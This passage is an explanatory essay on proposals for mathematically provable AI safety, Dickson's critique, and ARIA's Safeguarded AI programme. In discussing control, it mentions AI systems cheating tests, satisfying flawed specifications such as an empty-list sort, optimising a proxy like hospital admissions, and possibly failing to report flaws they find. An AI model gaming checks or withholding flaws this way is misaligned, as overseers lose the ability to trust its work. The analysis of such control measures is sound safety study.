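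Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they make anything. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, the most advanced cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a recent map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

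Some of the proposals are much more modest. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which might require little more than comparing each order with a list. That seems achievable, but it would not stop an AI that designed a new pathogen. Dickson's objection applies fully to their more ambitious proposal, a system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

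Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the general complaint that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

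The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only has to predict the world well enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The third is correct and is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that someone must still show that the scheme's model matches reality, and favors spending the time asking directly what could go wrong.

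Dickson adds that a proof about a machine is useful only if the actual machine matches the one the proof describes. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. Nobody has yet built the complete chain of trusted hardware that their plan requires.

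### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has paid for work on these ideas since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page on it. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

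In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the stage that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

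Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, the second for *Safeguarded AI*, redirects the £18 million once meant for specialised AI to an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

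ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where there is a good precedent. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and has funded eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code used in millions of Android devices.

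The programme grew out of a research area that Dalrymple (2023) set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. In August 2026 ARIA placed that area inside a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without changing any active funding. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's new direction is easier to specify than the old one because a firewall's inputs and outputs are exact data, while a power grid depends on weather, machinery and people. But ARIA originally planned to prove that a powerful AI's own actions were safe. A verified firewall instead protects one target from attack, whoever the attacker is, so an AI with a bad goal could still do harm elsewhere.

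### When AI finds the proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. People had done both for the seL4 microkernel, but only with enormous effort. AI has since made these steps much easier, and by late 2026 AI systems were producing long machine-checked proofs in research mathematics.

In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI could prove existing code correct in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When AI had to write both the code and the proof from a specification, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) mentions a newer system, AlphaProof Code, that verifies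 selected security properties of software, though people still review its specifications.

The need for such checks is also growing. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, work that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can't carefully review code written that quickly. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the code has to be right in every case.

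An AI can still satisfy the wrong specification. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That second condition makes it complete, because sorting is simple and everyone agrees on what it means.

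Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs much more than with modelling and specification, and he seems to have been right so far. Ammann similarly says of the new toolkit that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the result depends more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two candidates disagree. For the water tank, it could point out that the specification allows the town to run out of water. People would still have to decide how to weigh a shortage against an overflow. They would also be relying on the AI to report the flaws it found. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's progress depends partly on how aligned and reliable its AI tools are.

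### Is harm easier to specify than friendliness?

Some harmful effects are much easier to specify than friendliness. "The level never exceeds 100 cm" and "nobody can log in without valid credentials" are both exact, and neither involves deciding what is good for people in general. This approach avoids one of Yudkowsky's four problems, preserving a goal through self-modification, as long as every new version of the AI has to pass the same check. It still requires translating a human intention into mathematics, but that intention can be narrow.

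A list of forbidden effects has two further advantages over a goal. An AI can satisfy the list completely, while an AI told to maximise something always has a reason to seek more of it. People can also make the list stricter than necessary, for instance by forbidding levels above 95 cm, if they accept that it will rule out some harmless actions.

When people write the world model, they also avoid the difficulty that arose with the diamond maximizer. The inspector doesn't have to find the AI's concept of water level, because water level is a variable in a model that engineers wrote. But this works only for concepts that people can define. At level 4 of the specification scale, neural networks supply the meaning of harder concepts, such as "injured" or "consenting", and an inspector would have to check whether the networks had learned them correctly.

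Harm in general is far harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. A specification could forbid only advice that the AI believes is harmful, but checking this would require reading the AI's beliefs, which is the kind of inspection this approach was meant to avoid. A measurable substitute, such as hospital admissions, may track harm well until a capable AI starts to optimise for it.

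Harm can be hard to specify even when everything involved is software. One reader of Dickson's post gave the example of a program that sends ordinary-looking requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. One can prove that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers such a bug would require an exact model of every server it might contact, including the undiscovered bugs.

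Specifying particular harms is therefore easier than specifying friendliness, but specifying harm in general may be no easier. A short list of forbidden effects protects people well if the AI has few other ways to hurt them, as when it controls only a single valve. An AI agent with internet access has many other ways to hurt people.
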